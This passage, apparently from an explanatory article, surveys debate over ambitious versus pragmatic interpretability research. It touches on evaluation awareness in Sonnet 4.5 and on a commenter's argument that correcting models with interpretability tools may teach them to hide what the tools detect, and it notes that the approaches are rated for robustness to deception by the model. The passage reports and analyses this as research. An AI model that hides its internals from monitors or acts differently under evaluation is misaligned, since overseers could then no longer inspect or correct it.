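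DeepMind's team and Gao's both rely on stand-ins. DeepMind is mainly interested in future models, and it describes Sonnet 4.5 as "one of the best proxies available" for studying evaluation awareness in them. Sonnet 4.5 shows evaluation awareness but is far too complicated to explain fully. Gao's sparse models are much closer to being fully explained, but they only write Python.

Commenters on Gao's post disagreed about how much of the ambitious goal could be achieved in practice. One argued that using an interpretability tool to correct a model gives the model an incentive to hide whatever the tool detects, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade. Another, who supports much of this research, pointed to self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes one. This commenter saw little reason to keep calling the work ambitious if such effects force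 researchers to settle for approximate answers.

The dispute remains unresolved. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both camps get something important right and miss something. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, backs the search for mechanistic explanations as "an ambitious bet". *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the two approaches as suited to different purposes. It rates the pragmatic approach high for scalability and medium for robustness to deception by the model. It rates the ambitious approach low for scalability and high for robustness, but adds that ambitious results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and that "transferability to frontier models remains unclear". The high robustness rating is therefore a prediction about tools that don't yet exist at frontier scale.
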